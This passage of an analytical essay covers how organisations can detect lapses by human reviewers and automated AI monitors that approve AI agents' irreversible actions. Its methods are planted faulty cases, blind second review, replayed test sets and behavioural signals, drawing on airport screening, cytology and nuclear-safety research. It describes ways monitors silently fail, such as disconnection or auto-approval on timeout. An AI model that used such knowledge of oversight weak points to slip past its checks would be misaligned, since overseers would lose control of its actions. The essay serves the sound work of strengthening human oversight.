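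In *Test and Evaluation Plan for Threat Image Projection with the CTX 5000*, written for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Cormier and Fobes (1996) predicted that even well-trained screeners would get worse without planted images. Screeners would no longer see what threats look like and would forget the steps of a careful search. They would also become reluctant to raise alarms, because almost every alarm would be wrong and might get them into trouble. Planted images would let them practise and make raising an alarm worthwhile. These were predictions, not findings, but both the loss of skill and the reluctance would apply to a reviewer whose rejections mostly annoy the people waiting for the agent to finish.

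*Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes two ways the system works. For cabin baggage, the software projects a weapon into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. It can't show a fictional bag, because the screener can see the luggage on the belt. Screeners of hold baggage often work out of sight of the bags, so the software can show them a complete image of a bag that doesn't exist. If the screener flags the image in time, the software displays a message that it was planted. Otherwise, it displays a message that they missed a planted image.

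Hofer and Schwaninger studied one system that planted an image in 1 of every 50 bags and another that did so in 1 of every 30. Half of the planted bags in the hold baggage system contained nothing dangerous. They were used to measure how often screeners wrongly rejected a bag, which matters because a screener can catch nearly every weapon by flagging nearly every bag. In the cabin system, one screener flagged 19% of the bags that had no planted image, while some flagged none.

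Cormier and Fobes also specified how the system should run. A supervisor sets the average rate of planted images, but the timing varies unpredictably. A log records who was on duty, when each image appeared and what the screener decided. Only authorised staff can change the settings. Apart from the weapon, a planted image should look the same as a real one.

That last requirement is hard to meet. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, gave 83 screeners a set of 600 planted images from a European airport. About one in six had a visible flaw, such as a bomb lying at an odd angle to the laptop and belt beside it. Such misalignment made weapons easier to spot but had little effect on the airport's overall results. Without misalignment, screeners would have missed 12.8% of planted weapons instead of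 11.7%.

The choice of bag mattered much more. When Riz à Porta and colleagues left out bags with few items in them, the catch rate fell by about ten percentage points. A real attacker would presumably pick a cluttered bag. Hofer and Schwaninger found that the standard image library for cabin baggage was so easy that nearly every screener scored close to the maximum, so the scores hardly distinguished one screener from another. An organisation that plants cases should therefore worry at least as much about making them too easy as about making them look fake.

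### Planting cases at an agent gate

Unlike an airport, an approval gate has very few real cases to hide the planted ones among. The table shows the example gate when planted cases arrive at random and only they count towards the alarm.

| Planted cases a month | Share of all requests that are faulty | Alarm rule | False-alarm interval | Detection delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | Two misses in a row | 46 years | 30 months |
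| 1 | 24% | Any miss | 10 months | 2 months |
| 1 | 24% | Two misses in a row | 9 years | 6 months |
| 4 | 53% | Any miss | 2.5 months | 2 weeks |
| 4 | 53% | Two misses in a row | 27.5 months | 1.5 months |
| 4 | 53% | Three misses in a row | 23 years | 3.5 months |

Planting four cases a month with the two-in-a-row rule cuts the detection delay from 30 months to 1.5, and an attentive reviewer sets off a false alarm only every 27.5 months. But more than half of the requests would then be faulty, instead of one in twenty. As Buser notes, people are better at finding things that come up often. A reviewer who expects every other request to be faulty will probably catch a larger share of the faulty ones than they would at a normal gate, and may also wrongly reject more sound ones.

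The organisation can lower the share of faulty actions the reviewer sees by planting sound ones, as the hold baggage system does with harmless bags. Planting nine a month would bring the faulty share down to about 25% and show whether the reviewer has begun to reject everything. Bringing it back to 5% would take 76 a month, and the reviewer would then spend nearly all their time on made-up requests. With only one planted faulty action a month, about 19 sound ones would be enough to reach 5%. Frequent tests therefore either make faults seem more common than they are or require the reviewer to handle many made-up requests.

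#### Timing

Random timing makes detection slightly slower. With one planted case on the same date each month, a decline in attention goes undetected for 1.5 months on average. With the same number of cases at completely random times, the average is two months, because some gaps are long. The extra half month is worth it, since a reviewer who knows that the test comes on the first of the month needs to read carefully only on that day. Picking a random day within each month keeps the delay close to 1.5 months, but after that month's planted case, the reviewer knows there won't be another until the next month.

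#### Building a convincing case

Both airport methods can be adapted to test reviewers of AI agents. The organisation can invent a whole request, which works if the reviewer sees only what the approval gate displays. A careful reviewer who can open the repository or look up the customer will soon discover that the request is fake, and will reject it for that reason rather than because the action is unsafe. In that case it is better to change one detail of a real request, such as the folder that the agent will delete. This delays real work, since the reviewer must then review the original request.

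Old incidents are a good source of planted cases because they show how agents actually go wrong. The cases should vary in difficulty. If attentive reviewers catch every planted case, a reviewer could lose much of their skill without missing one.

#### Stopping the action

An inattentive reviewer will approve about half of the planted cases, so something other than the reviewer has to stop the action. The simplest block is a hidden label that the execution system checks before it runs anything. If the label gets lost, the planted action runs and causes the accident that the gate was meant to prevent. A second, independent barrier makes this much less likely. For example, the planted action can carry a credential that has no authority over live systems, or point to a copy of the database. The organisation should test both barriers with harmless actions first.

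Other people and agents may also act on an approval. A colleague who sees that the reviewer has approved a deletion may start work that depends on it, and another agent may do so within seconds. The system therefore has to withdraw the approval of a planted action immediately and notify anyone who could have seen it.

#### Feedback

Airports tell screeners immediately whether they caught a planted image. A reviewer of an AI agent who rejects a planted case also needs to be told promptly that it was planted, or they may report an incident and send engineers looking for a fault in the agent.

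The delay of 1.5 months assumes that an inattentive reviewer has a 50% chance of missing each planted case, whatever happened with the last one. Feedback can change those odds, because a reviewer who is told immediately about a miss will probably pay attention for a while, and the next planted case may arrive only a week later. Someone who alternates between a miss and a week of careful reading would never miss two in a row. A CUSUM score works better here because it carries earlier misses forward, and it would raise an alarm at this reviewer's third miss.

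#### Renewing the cases

Planting four cases a month uses up 48 cases a year, and more if reviewers at different gates compare notes. Cormier and Fobes worried about the small number of images available in 1996 and planned to check whether screeners recognised repeats, although the pilot would involve only three or four people. A memorable request, such as one to delete the payroll database, is probably easier to recognise than an X-ray image. New cases are also needed whenever the model behind the agent changes, because the new model may make mistakes that the old cases don't include.

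Planted cases test the reviewer but not the path that brings actions to them, and even an attentive reviewer can't stop an action that never reaches them. Airports cover this gap with covert tests, in which people try to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. An organisation could similarly instruct an agent to attempt a forbidden action in a copy of its live environment.

### Reviewing past actions a second time

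Planted cases contain only faults that someone thought of. Blind second review is a way to look for others. A second reviewer judges real past actions without knowing what the first one decided, and the organisation compares the verdicts. The review can start with old records, so a worried manager can have the last two years of decisions checked within days. At the example gate, that means 96 actions, of which about five would be faulty.

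Laboratories that examine cervical smears for signs of cancer have used second readings for decades. *Regulatory Closure of Cervical Cytology Laboratories*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, gives an example. A laboratory reads 1,000 slides and finds 20 abnormal. A second reading of the other 980 finds five more, so the laboratory missed 5 of the 25 abnormal slides, or 20%. The calculation requires a random sample of slides, because re-reading only high-risk cases may reveal problems but can't give a valid miss rate.

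Estimating a catch rate by re-reading also assumes that the second reader misses nothing. Renshaw, Brimo and Auger (2009), in *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology*, report that most American laboratories use re-reading to estimate their catch rates at well above 95%, while large blinded studies put them at around 80%. Misses by the re-readers accounted for much of the difference. The paper also cites an earlier trial in which re-reading caught only 30% of abnormal slides, and none of those with more serious abnormalities.

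Poor second reading makes the first reading look good. Gill (2012), in *Automated Cytology Workload*, a comment to a federal advisory committee, points out that a laboratory can measure a first-reader miss rate of about 5% under very different conditions. The first reader may catch 90% of abnormal slides and the second 50% of the rest, or the first may catch only 70% and the second 12.5% of the rest. Gill also cites a laboratory that re-read 200,000 tests in three months and found no errors by 33 of its 65 screeners. Gill suspects that the re-reading was poor, though a manager might find the result reassuring.

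#### Estimating what both reviewers missed

The solution is to have the second reviewer judge the rejected actions too. Let $m$ be the number of faulty actions that both reviewers reject, $a$ the number that only the first rejects, and $b$ the number that only the second rejects. The second reviewer has found $m+b$ faulty actions, and the first caught $m$ of those, which gives an estimate of the first reviewer's catch rate. Applying the same reasoning to all faulty actions gives the number that neither caught:

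$$\text{first reviewer's catch rate} \approx \frac{m}{m+b} \qquad\qquad \text{missed by both} \approx \frac{ab}{m}$$

Suppose both reviewers reject 72 actions, the first alone rejects 18 and the second alone rejects 8. The first reviewer rejected 72 of the 80 actions that the second rejected, so the first's estimated catch rate is 90%, and about two faulty actions got past both. If the second reviewer had seen only actions the first had approved, the organisation would know about the 8 but could not tell how good the second reviewer was.

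Renshaw, Brimo and Auger used a similar correction at a hospital laboratory in Montreal. Before each full reading, a colleague looked at the slide for 45 to 90 seconds. The full reader didn't know the result, and a pathologist settled disagreements. The quick readers saw the abnormal slides as well as the normal ones, so the laboratory could measure how many abnormal slides they missed and adjust for it.

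The calculation assumes that the two reviewers make their mistakes independently. Suppose neither reviewer can recognise 20 out of 100 faulty actions, and the first catches 90% of the other 80. The calculation still gives a catch rate of 90%, although the true figure is 72%. Two people with the same training may share blind spots, as may two automated monitors built on the same model. Hiding the first reviewer's verdict from the second prevents copying but doesn't remove shared blind spots.

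The second reviewer can also introduce error by rejecting sound actions. *Error Rates in Cervical Cytological Screening Tests*, an early study, estimated misses by retesting a sample of patients after three months, and initially ignored false positives on the retest. Ignoring them at the example gate would be a serious mistake. If the second reviewer wrongly rejects 2% of sound actions, that produces about 0.9 apparent misses a year, nearly four times the number an attentive first reviewer actually makes. Somebody therefore has to examine every disagreement, as the pathologists did in Montreal.

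#### How many cases a second reviewer must read

The Montreal study covered 51,792 slides over 16 months, and each screener read between 281 and 6,798. Individual catch rates ranged from 64% to 100%, but chance could explain much of that range. Only about 3% of slides were abnormal, so a screener who read 281 would have seen about nine abnormal ones. Even with all 51,792 slides, the laboratory didn't have enough data to measure catch rates for the more serious abnormalities.

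Government inspections used far fewer slides. According to CDC, outside inspectors re-read at least 0.1% of a laboratory's annual volume, with a minimum of 100 slides. At the rate of abnormal slides in CDC's example, 100 random slides would include two or three abnormal ones, spread across everyone who worked there. That may be enough to reveal gross carelessness, but it is too few to measure how often any one person catches an abnormal slide.

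Smaller declines take more cases to detect. Because only 3% of slides are abnormal, using the earlier rule of three misses in seven to detect a fall to 50% would take about 230 slides. Detecting a fall to 80% with similar reliability takes around 70 abnormal cases, which means about 2,300 slides, or 29 years at the example gate.

Blind second review therefore can't make up for a shortage of faulty actions, but it can uncover misses that would otherwise stay hidden. At the example gate, the two-in-a-row rule has a delay of 80 months when half of the misses stay hidden. A second reviewer who finds 80% of misses would cut that delay to about 41 months.

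### Replaying cases to an automated monitor

An automated monitor can judge the same case repeatedly without tiring or remembering it, whereas a human reviewer's memory spoils the test after the first time. An organisation can therefore store thousands of cases and rerun them all whenever it changes the monitor's model or instructions. With 1,000 faulty actions, it can measure a catch rate of 90% to within about two percentage points. It would notice a fall to 80% before the new version started reviewing real actions, so the detection delay for this kind of decline is effectively zero.

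Replaying stored cases won't detect a decline that occurs because the agent has changed and started making mistakes those cases don't contain. A large collection may also be unrepresentative, since nearly all of the thousand cases would have to come from other gates or be invented. If developers use the stored cases to train or adjust the monitor, its score on them will rise without any improvement on new cases. Keeping some cases aside for testing reduces that risk.

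A replay usually runs on a copy of the monitor, so it doesn't show whether the deployed one works. An update may have disconnected the deployed monitor from the agent, or the gate may approve actions automatically when the monitor takes too long to respond. The monitor may be running outdated instructions, or its rejections may no longer block actions. These are dormant failures in the original engineering sense, and a planted case in the live system can reveal them.

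The simple formula works well here, because a disconnected monitor misses every planted case. If the connection fails once a year and the organisation plants an obvious faulty action every day, the monitor is disconnected for an average of half a day a year, or 0.14% of the time. Daily planted cases would wear out a human reviewer, but they add very little work for an automated monitor. An obvious fault also keeps false alarms rare, since a working monitor should almost never miss it. Subtler cases are better left for the replay.

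#### Correcting an AI reviewer's catch rate

When a reviewer writes comments instead of a simple verdict, someone has to decide whether a comment identifies the planted fault. Organisations may give that job to another AI model, which also makes mistakes. *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (Farrag, 2026) shows how to measure and correct for these mistakes. The study tested AI reviewers on 47 software design documents with nine planted defects each, and three AI judges decided which defects each review had found.

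To check the judges, Farrag inserted planted findings, which correctly described a defect, and also asked them about sham defects that were not really in the documents. The judges recognised 3,362 of 3,384 planted findings and wrongly credited 26 of 2,256 shams. If $s$ is the share of planted findings that judges recognise, $f$ the share of shams that they credit, and $p$ the catch rate they report, then

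$$p = s \times \text{true rate} + f \times (1-\text{true rate}) \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad \text{true rate} = \frac{p-f}{s-f}$$

With judges this accurate, the correction is usually tiny. It matters more when their accuracy depends on whose work they are judging. A five-stage review process appeared to find 44.9% of the defects, against 50.4% for a single reviewer. The judges credited more shams to the five-stage process, at 3.9%, so the correction widened the gap from 5.4 percentage points to 7.8. The formula assumes judges err as often on genuine reviews as on the made-up findings, which Farrag acknowledges may not be true.

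Some of the defects contradicted an agreement that appeared only in the conversation behind the design. A reviewer model with access to that conversation found 416 out of 423, while the same model without it found one. A large gap was expected, because Farrag chose defects that the document alone didn't reveal. But a manager who planted such a case at a gate without checking what the reviewer could see would record a miss, and might conclude that an attentive reviewer had stopped reading.

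Farrag also tested the reviewers on 11 documents, each containing a real defect that developers had later corrected. Depending on the setup, the reviewers found three to five of these defects, compared with 79% to 88% of the planted defects that were visible in the document. Eleven cases are too few for a precise comparison, and the real defects may have been unusually subtle, since the original developers had overlooked them. Real faulty actions that reach an approval gate may be subtle for the same reason.

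## Signals from everyday reviewing behaviour

A reviewer who sees four irreversible actions a month usually has other work, and may spend the day approving code changes, refunds or customer emails. The software that handles those requests records every verdict, its timing and any comments, so the organisation can look for inattention without inventing faulty actions or paying a second reviewer. If inattention is a habit, it should appear in this routine work before the reviewer approves an irreversible mistake.

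Suppose the reviewer at the example gate also handles 400 routine requests a month, about 20 each working day. The approval-rate test needs 560 actions, which would take nearly twelve years at the gate but six weeks with routine requests, if those were faulty equally often. Review times could give evidence even sooner, because every request has a review time.

### Four hundred reviewers of agent-written code

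Yu and colleagues show how such records change over time. The 400 reviewers they studied had each judged at least ten pull requests from AI agents, and together wrote 11,429 reviews over seven months. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code that someone reviews before merging it.

Yu and colleagues split each reviewer's history at its midpoint, and found the rise in approvals from 30.1% to 36.8% reported earlier. Dividing the histories into tenths gives a wider gap, from 27.9% in the first tenth to 42.4% in the last. Requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. (The remaining reviews contained comments but no verdict.)

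Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments on particular lines of code, down from 1.01 per review to 0.79. Those whose approval rate rose by more than ten percentage points wrote about half a comment less per review, while those whose approval rate hardly changed wrote about as many as before. Yu and colleagues consider this the best sign that people were inspecting the code less closely. But a reviewer who finds nothing wrong has little to comment on, so better code would also produce more approvals and fewer comments.

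The median time to a review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. This is measured from when the agent opens the pull request, so it includes time when nobody was looking at it. Yu and colleagues think a growing backlog is the most likely explanation for the increase. This is a problem for the common advice to watch for approvals that come too quickly, because a manager who followed it would have concluded that these reviewers were taking more care.

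Reading time would be a better measure, but the software would have to record when the reviewer opened the request and when they were working on it. *Looks Fine to Me* found that participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught a silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed one. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably distinguish the two. Participants probably spent some of the extra five minutes fixing the defect they had caught.

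### Whether the agents' code improved

All four main agents in the study received updates during 2025, which may have improved their code. Yu and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that this explains all of the rise in approval. Pull requests did not get smaller. In regressions for individual reviewers, approval rose with the number of reviews they had done and hardly at all with the date. Reviewers who judged several agents became more lenient towards Copilot, Devin and Codex by similar amounts, which would be a coincidence if only one agent had improved.

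In January 2025, reviewers in the same projects approved 30.7% of agents' pull requests and 37.8% of people's. By June the human figure had fallen to 29.1%, and the agents' figure was about ten points higher.

The comparison with human code rules out general leniency but not improvement in the agents, because I would expect the same divergence if the agents had improved and human programmers had not. The regressions are also weak evidence, because reviewers gain experience as time passes, and the two effects are hard to separate with only ten or twenty reviews.

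Pinna, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI Coding Agents*, measured how often projects merged pull requests from the same dataset. Copilot's merge rate stayed flat over 11 weeks, although its reviewers' approval rates had risen the most, by 9.1 points. Devin's merge rate rose by 0.77 points a week over 32 weeks, but its reviewers' approval rates rose by only 3.8 points, which could be due to chance. If reviewers were approving more because the code had improved, approval rates should have risen more for Devin than for Copilot. But the people merging the code may also have stopped reading it, so merge rates can't establish how good it was.

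The mix of pull requests that people review can change too. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the share of agents' pull requests that received no review fell from over 50% around May 2025 to roughly 12% by February 2026. If the previously unreviewed ones were mostly easy, reviewing them would raise the approval rate even if reviewers stayed just as attentive. These months overlap only with the end of the period that Yu and colleagues studied.

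Other evidence suggests that reviewers treat agents' code with more suspicion than people's. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code. This difference doesn't show how scrutiny changes over time, so reviewers could start out suspicious and still relax later.

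### From a trend to one reviewer

Even if habituation explains the whole trend, a manager can't use the trend to identify which reviewers have stopped paying attention. The average reviewer's approval rate rose by about six points, but the standard deviation of the individual changes was 25 points. Only 52% of reviewers became more approving, while 28% became less approving and 20% did not change.

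Most of that spread could be chance. The median reviewer had 17 reviews. If they approve a third of pull requests throughout, and the midpoint splits their history into eight reviews and nine, the difference between the two halves has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\tfrac13 \times \tfrac23 \times \left(\tfrac18+\tfrac19\right)} \approx 0.23$$

or 23 percentage points. Suppose a manager flags everyone whose approval rate rises by more than 25 points. That would flag about 14% of reviewers who had not changed at all, and about 20% of those whose true approval rate had risen by six points. A flag therefore has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.5, compared with 5 for a confirmed miss at the example gate.

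A standard test needs about 740 reviews before the change and 740 after it to reliably detect a six-point rise in one person. Only 52 of the 400 reviewers had at least 50 reviews. A reviewer who handles 400 routine requests a month would supply enough in under four months, but the work itself may also change in that time.

Yu and colleagues suggest auditing reviewers who approve many requests in a row. At the example gate, an attentive reviewer has a 40% chance of approving all 20 actions in a given run, and an inattentive one has a 60% chance. It is reasonable to recheck the actions in a long streak, but the streak is very weak evidence of whether the reviewer is attentive.

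### Comparing reviewers with their own past

Reviewers differ in speed and strictness, so a manager should compare each reviewer with their own earlier record. The comparison also has to account for the type of change and the agent that wrote it. Pinna and colleagues found that projects merged 82.1% of agents' documentation changes but only 66.1% of their new features. If approvals follow the same pattern, moving two fifths of a reviewer's work from features to documentation would raise their approval rate by about six points, as much as the average rise in the study of 400 reviewers. Projects also merged 83.0% of Codex's bug fixes but 45.6% of Devin's.

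For review time, the adjustment could take the form of a regression:

$$\ln(\text{time}) = \text{reviewer's usual level} + b\,\ln(\text{length}) + \text{task type} + \text{agent version} + r$$

The residual $r$ is the part of the review time that the other terms don't explain. Taking logarithms turns a given percentage change in review time into a fixed change in $r$, so halving the time lowers $r$ by 0.69 whether the request normally takes two minutes or twenty. *Risk-Adjusted learning curve assessment using comparative probability metrics* (2025) similarly expresses an acceptable departure from standard performance as a fixed percentage of the standard for each case.

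The manager can then run a CUSUM on the residuals. Suppose they follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, so that about two thirds of reviews take between 0.37 and 2.7 times as long as expected. To look for a halving of review time, each review scores

$$\ell = -0.69\,r - 0.24$$

A review that takes the expected time lowers the total by 0.24, and one that takes half as long raises it by 0.24. As before, the total can't fall below zero. The table uses alarm thresholds that give the same interval between false alarms as the rule of two misses in a row. Its delays come from a standard approximation.

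| Reviews monitored | False-alarm interval if the regression is right | Detection delay when review time halves | False-alarm interval if requests become 20% quicker to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 irreversible actions a month | 46 years | 5.5 months | 4 years |
| 400 routine actions a month | 46 years | 2 working days | 3.5 months |

Even the review times on the gate's own four actions are enough to detect a halving in 5.5 months, compared with 30 months for two misses in a row. But the last column shows that the method is fragile. If a new version of the agent writes clearer requests, and attentive reviewers get through them 20% faster, the CUSUM on routine work will wrongly flag one of them every few months. More data makes this worse, because the method becomes sensitive enough to detect any small error in the regression.

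The agent-version term is meant to prevent such errors. The organisation can estimate it from all reviewers together, on the reasoning that if everyone speeds up when the agent changes, the requests have probably become easier. But the adjustment would also hide a decline that all reviewers share, which is what Yu and colleagues suspect happened.

Choosing the baseline period is difficult. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) demonstrates a CUSUM chart for a hospital that bases its target on patients treated in the first year and adjusts for each patient's risk. A reviewer's first months may be a poor baseline, because newcomers may read slowly while they are still learning what is normal. If the baseline period starts later, the reviewer's attention could already have declined.

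One way to reduce these problems is to monitor $b$, which measures how much longer the reviewer spends on longer requests. Someone who reads everything normally takes longer over a long request than a short one, while someone who approves on sight takes about the same time regardless of length. A reviewer who has merely become faster can keep the same $b$. *Monitoring of process and risk-adjusted medical outcomes using a multi-stage MEWMA chart* (2020) proposes monitoring regression coefficients like $b$ for medical treatment, and acknowledges that this is more complex than monitoring the outcomes.

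### Overrides, questions and predictions

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) proposes three behavioural signs that oversight is weakening. The first concerns review time, and includes reviews that don't take longer as the agent's work becomes more complex. The second is that the reviewer overrides the agent less often. The third is that the reviewer doesn't ask for more information when the stakes rise. This position paper reports no measurements of how well these signs work.

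For overrides, they cite *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017), which examined how 112 primary care clinicians responded to more than 1.5 million computer alerts. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per patient visit. They were also less likely to accept reminders when more of the reminders were repeats. The number of patients they saw made no difference, and their acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time.

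Fatigue leads doctors to override more alerts because dismissing an alert is the easy option. At an approval gate, fatigue should instead produce fewer overrides, since the easy option is to approve. The study therefore supports the idea that override rates respond to the volume and repetitiveness of requests, but it doesn't show that a falling rate identifies an inattentive reviewer of AI agents.

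It also illustrates a practical problem, which is that a rate that is already very low has almost no room to fall. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts, and rejections at an approval gate are similarly rare. An attentive reviewer at the example gate rejects 4.5% of actions and an inattentive one rejects 2.5%. Both rates would be lower with a better agent.

Requests for information are more promising because a reviewer can make one for every action, including the sound ones. Suppose an attentive reviewer opens the underlying record for 95% of irreversible actions, and an inattentive one for 60%. Failing to open it then has a likelihood ratio of 8, so it is stronger evidence of inattention than a miss. An alarm triggered by two such failures in a row would detect a decline in just over two months and give a false alarm about every nine years. These percentages are invented, so an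 organisation would need to measure its own reviewers before relying on them.

Reviewers who learn that the organisation counts these clicks can easily open every record without reading it. Mitchell and colleagues warn about this problem, which is an example of Goodhart's law. They add that behavioural monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers might reuse the data to judge performance.

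A correct prediction of the agent's action is harder to fake. *Stop Pressing 1*, Sabri's poster at the DEF CON 34 security conference, proposes that reviewers type what they expect the agent to do before they can approve a request. The software then compares the prediction with what the agent does. The test requests include hidden parameter changes and misleading summaries, and the design also counts how often reviewers flag clean requests. Sabri describes a pilot in high school computer science classes, but the published abstracts give no catch rates or other results.

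### Near misses and accident precursors

Safety engineers also learn from near misses, which are events that could have led to an accident but didn't. At an approval gate, a near miss might occur when a reviewer approves a faulty deletion but a missing permission blocks it. Such events reveal the same weakness as an approval that causes harm, and an organisation with good safeguards will see more of them than accidents.

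The US nuclear regulator scores events at nuclear plants by how close they came to damaging the reactor core. Under the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, when something disturbs a plant, such as a loss of outside power, staff calculate the probability that the core would be damaged given what happened. When safety equipment is degraded but hasn't been needed, they calculate how much the probability of core damage rose while the problem lasted.

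A degraded condition counts as a precursor if it raised that probability by at least one in a million. For a disturbance, the threshold is one in a million or the risk from a particular standard disturbance at that plant, whichever is higher. Precursors of either kind are called "important" at one in ten thousand or more, and "significant" at one in a thousand or more.

Hunter (2025), in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, reports that plants submitted 165 event reports in 2024. Staff selected 24 for analysis and found only nine precursors, and an inspection finding added a tenth. At the Watts Bar plant, an operator wrongly closed a valve on one cooling system while its backup was out for maintenance, then reopened it four minutes later. Staff did not count this as a precursor because the risk was too low. They did count a faulty ventilation controller for an emergency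 generator at Catawba, which had gone uncorrected for 274 days.

An inattentive reviewer resembles the ventilation controller at Catawba. At the example gate, inattention adds an expected 0.08 misses a month, or about 0.5 over six months. If one miss in a hundred would cause a disaster, those six months raised the probability of disaster by about half a percentage point, even if no faulty action arrived. This calculation helps rank known problems, but it can't detect inattention. Most organisations would also have to guess the one-in-a-hundred figure, whereas the NRC has detailed risk models of each plant.

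Scoring also keeps many minor events from obscuring a few serious ones. US plants had 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, and two of them accounted for about 65% of the total risk. A simple count would have given those two less than 3% of the weight.

### Whether small events predict large ones

The case for watching minor mistakes goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who proposed in the 1930s that for every major injury at work there are 29 minor injuries and 300 incidents without injury. Many safety managers concluded from this ratio, usually drawn as a triangle, that reducing minor incidents would also prevent deaths.

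Critics dispute both the ratio and the conclusion. Yorio and Moore summarise the main objections in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*. Heinrich's original data are unavailable, so nobody can check the ratio, and Manuele argues that fatal accidents often happen without warning from lesser ones. *Beyond the Safety Triangle* reports Hale's view that major and minor injuries share few causes and that near misses give better warning of disasters than minor injuries do.

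Yorio and Moore tested the idea on 27,446 US mines between 2000 and 2012. Each additional reported incident without injury raised the odds of a death at the same mine in the following year by 8%. Larger mines have more incidents of every kind, and the increase fell to 2% after adjusting for hours worked and other injuries. After the same adjustment, each permanently disabling injury raised the odds by 37%, and less serious injuries no longer predicted deaths.

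Small events therefore carried some information about large ones, but each carried very little. If each incident raises the odds of a death by 8%, it takes 21 incidents to multiply those odds by five, and at 2% it takes 81. The type of event also mattered, which favours the NRC's approach of asking how each one could have led to an accident. At an approval gate, a reviewer who approves the deletion of a test database without checking its name has made the same error that could destroy a live one. Overlooking a spelling mistake in a customer email is weaker evidence, because the reviewer may not care about spelling.

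An organisation would struggle to work out from its own records which minor mistakes matter. Yorio and Moore also tried predicting deaths from month to month instead of year to year. Even with thousands of mines, so many months had no incidents or deaths that no predictor had a detectable effect.

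## Whether tests and routine reviews predict attention to a rare real action

Planted cases and routine reviews both produce far more data than the 2.4 real faulty actions that reach the example gate each year. Supporters argue that a manager is better off with a fairly good measure this month than with a perfect one in three years. The objection is that only real faulty actions are certain to test whether a reviewer catches them, since a reviewer can catch planted cases and read routine requests carefully, yet still approve a real irreversible mistake.

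There is good evidence from airports about whether people who catch more planted cases than their colleagues also catch more real ones. A manager at an approval gate, though, wants to know whether one reviewer's score on planted cases falls when that reviewer's attention to real cases falls, and there is much less evidence about that.

### Four years of planted images at one airport

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,199,838 planted images that 728 cabin baggage screeners saw at a European airport between July 2015 and June 2019. The software was set to add an image of a weapon to 2.9% of bag scans. The screeners knew the software was measuring them.

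To find out how many images it takes to rank screeners, Buser and colleagues split each screener's images at random into two halves and checked how well the two catch rates agreed across all the screeners. They repeated this 10,000 times. The result is the reliability of the score, meaning the share of its variation that reflects real differences between people. It rose with the number of images $n$ almost exactly as a standard formula predicts. That formula can take the form

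$$\text{reliability} = \frac{n}{n+k}$$

where $k$ is the number of images at which half of the variation is real. At the airport, $k$ was about 40 in the first half-year and 81 in the last.

| Reliability | Images per screener, first half-year | Images per screener, last half-year | Average over four years | Time to collect the average at four planted cases a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 189 | 125 | 2.6 years |
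| 0.8 | 159 | 324 | 214 | 4.5 years |
| 0.9 | 357 | 728 | 481 | 10 years |

A reliability of 0.7 is enough for a first indication or for comparing groups. If a low score has consequences for the person, such as compulsory retraining, Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8. A typical screener saw 345 planted images in half a year, so the airport could usually reach 0.8. Reaching 0.9 required 728 images, and no screener saw that many in the last half-year.

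### Why ranking people takes longer than noticing a collapse

When the images were still fairly hard, about 100 of them gave a reliability of 0.7. An approval gate with four planted cases a month would take 25 months to collect that many. This doesn't necessarily rule the method out, because most of those cases are needed to distinguish between people who are nearly equally good.

Suppose reviewers catch 90% of planted cases on average. After 100 cases, chance alone moves a reviewer's score by about three percentage points. If the reliability is 0.7, the reviewers' true catch rates must then have a standard deviation of about 4.6 points. Ranking these reviewers is slow because a manager has to measure differences of a few points. A standard test would need about 880 planted cases per reviewer to reliably distinguish a catch rate of 92% from one of 88%.

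A fall in a reviewer's score from 90% to 50% is nearly nine times as large as the typical difference between attentive reviewers. After seven planted cases, chance moves a score by about 11 points, which is enough to hide the differences between attentive reviewers but not usually enough to hide a fall of 40 points. Seven cases take less than two months to collect, and a rule that flags anyone who misses at least three of them catches 77% of inattentive reviewers. Planted cases can therefore work well for detecting a reviewer who has stopped reading, even if they are useless for deciding who deserves a bonus.

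The calculation assumes that a reviewer who stops reading real requests also stops reading planted ones. The reliability figures can't establish this because they describe differences between people. A score can also be reliable while measuring something slightly different from what the manager cares about.

### Scores that drift towards the maximum

The number of images needed doubled over the four years because the screeners' scores clustered near the top. Chance variation also shrank, but more slowly than the real differences between screeners. The average catch rate was below 90% in the first five half-years and at least 90% in the rest.

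Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had become more skilled, through experience, training or better recruitment, or had learned to recognise the images. The airport's two image libraries held about 1,000 images each, with every weapon shown from four angles, and the airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year. The researchers recommend replacing the easiest images once the average catch rate approaches 90%.

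The two explanations have very different consequences at an approval gate. If reviewers have become more skilled, they might miss only 2% of planted cases when attentive. For a reviewer who would catch only 50% when inattentive, a miss is then 25 times as likely under inattention as under attention. Planted cases therefore become better for detecting a collapse in attention, though worse for ranking reviewers.

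Recognising planted cases can hide a reviewer's inattention. Suppose a reviewer recognises half of the planted cases from earlier ones and rejects all of those, but has become inattentive and catches only 50% of the rest and 50% of real faulty actions. They score 75% on planted cases, and the average wait for two misses in a row is 20 planted cases, compared with 6 if they recognised none. At four planted cases a month, that is five months instead of one and a half.

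### From planted images to real weapons

The airport also ran covert tests with real prohibited items. Buser and colleagues compared the results of 1,184 of these tests with the same screeners' scores on planted images in the half-year before and after. They adjusted for the type of item, the checkpoint, the X-ray machine and the difficulty of the test.

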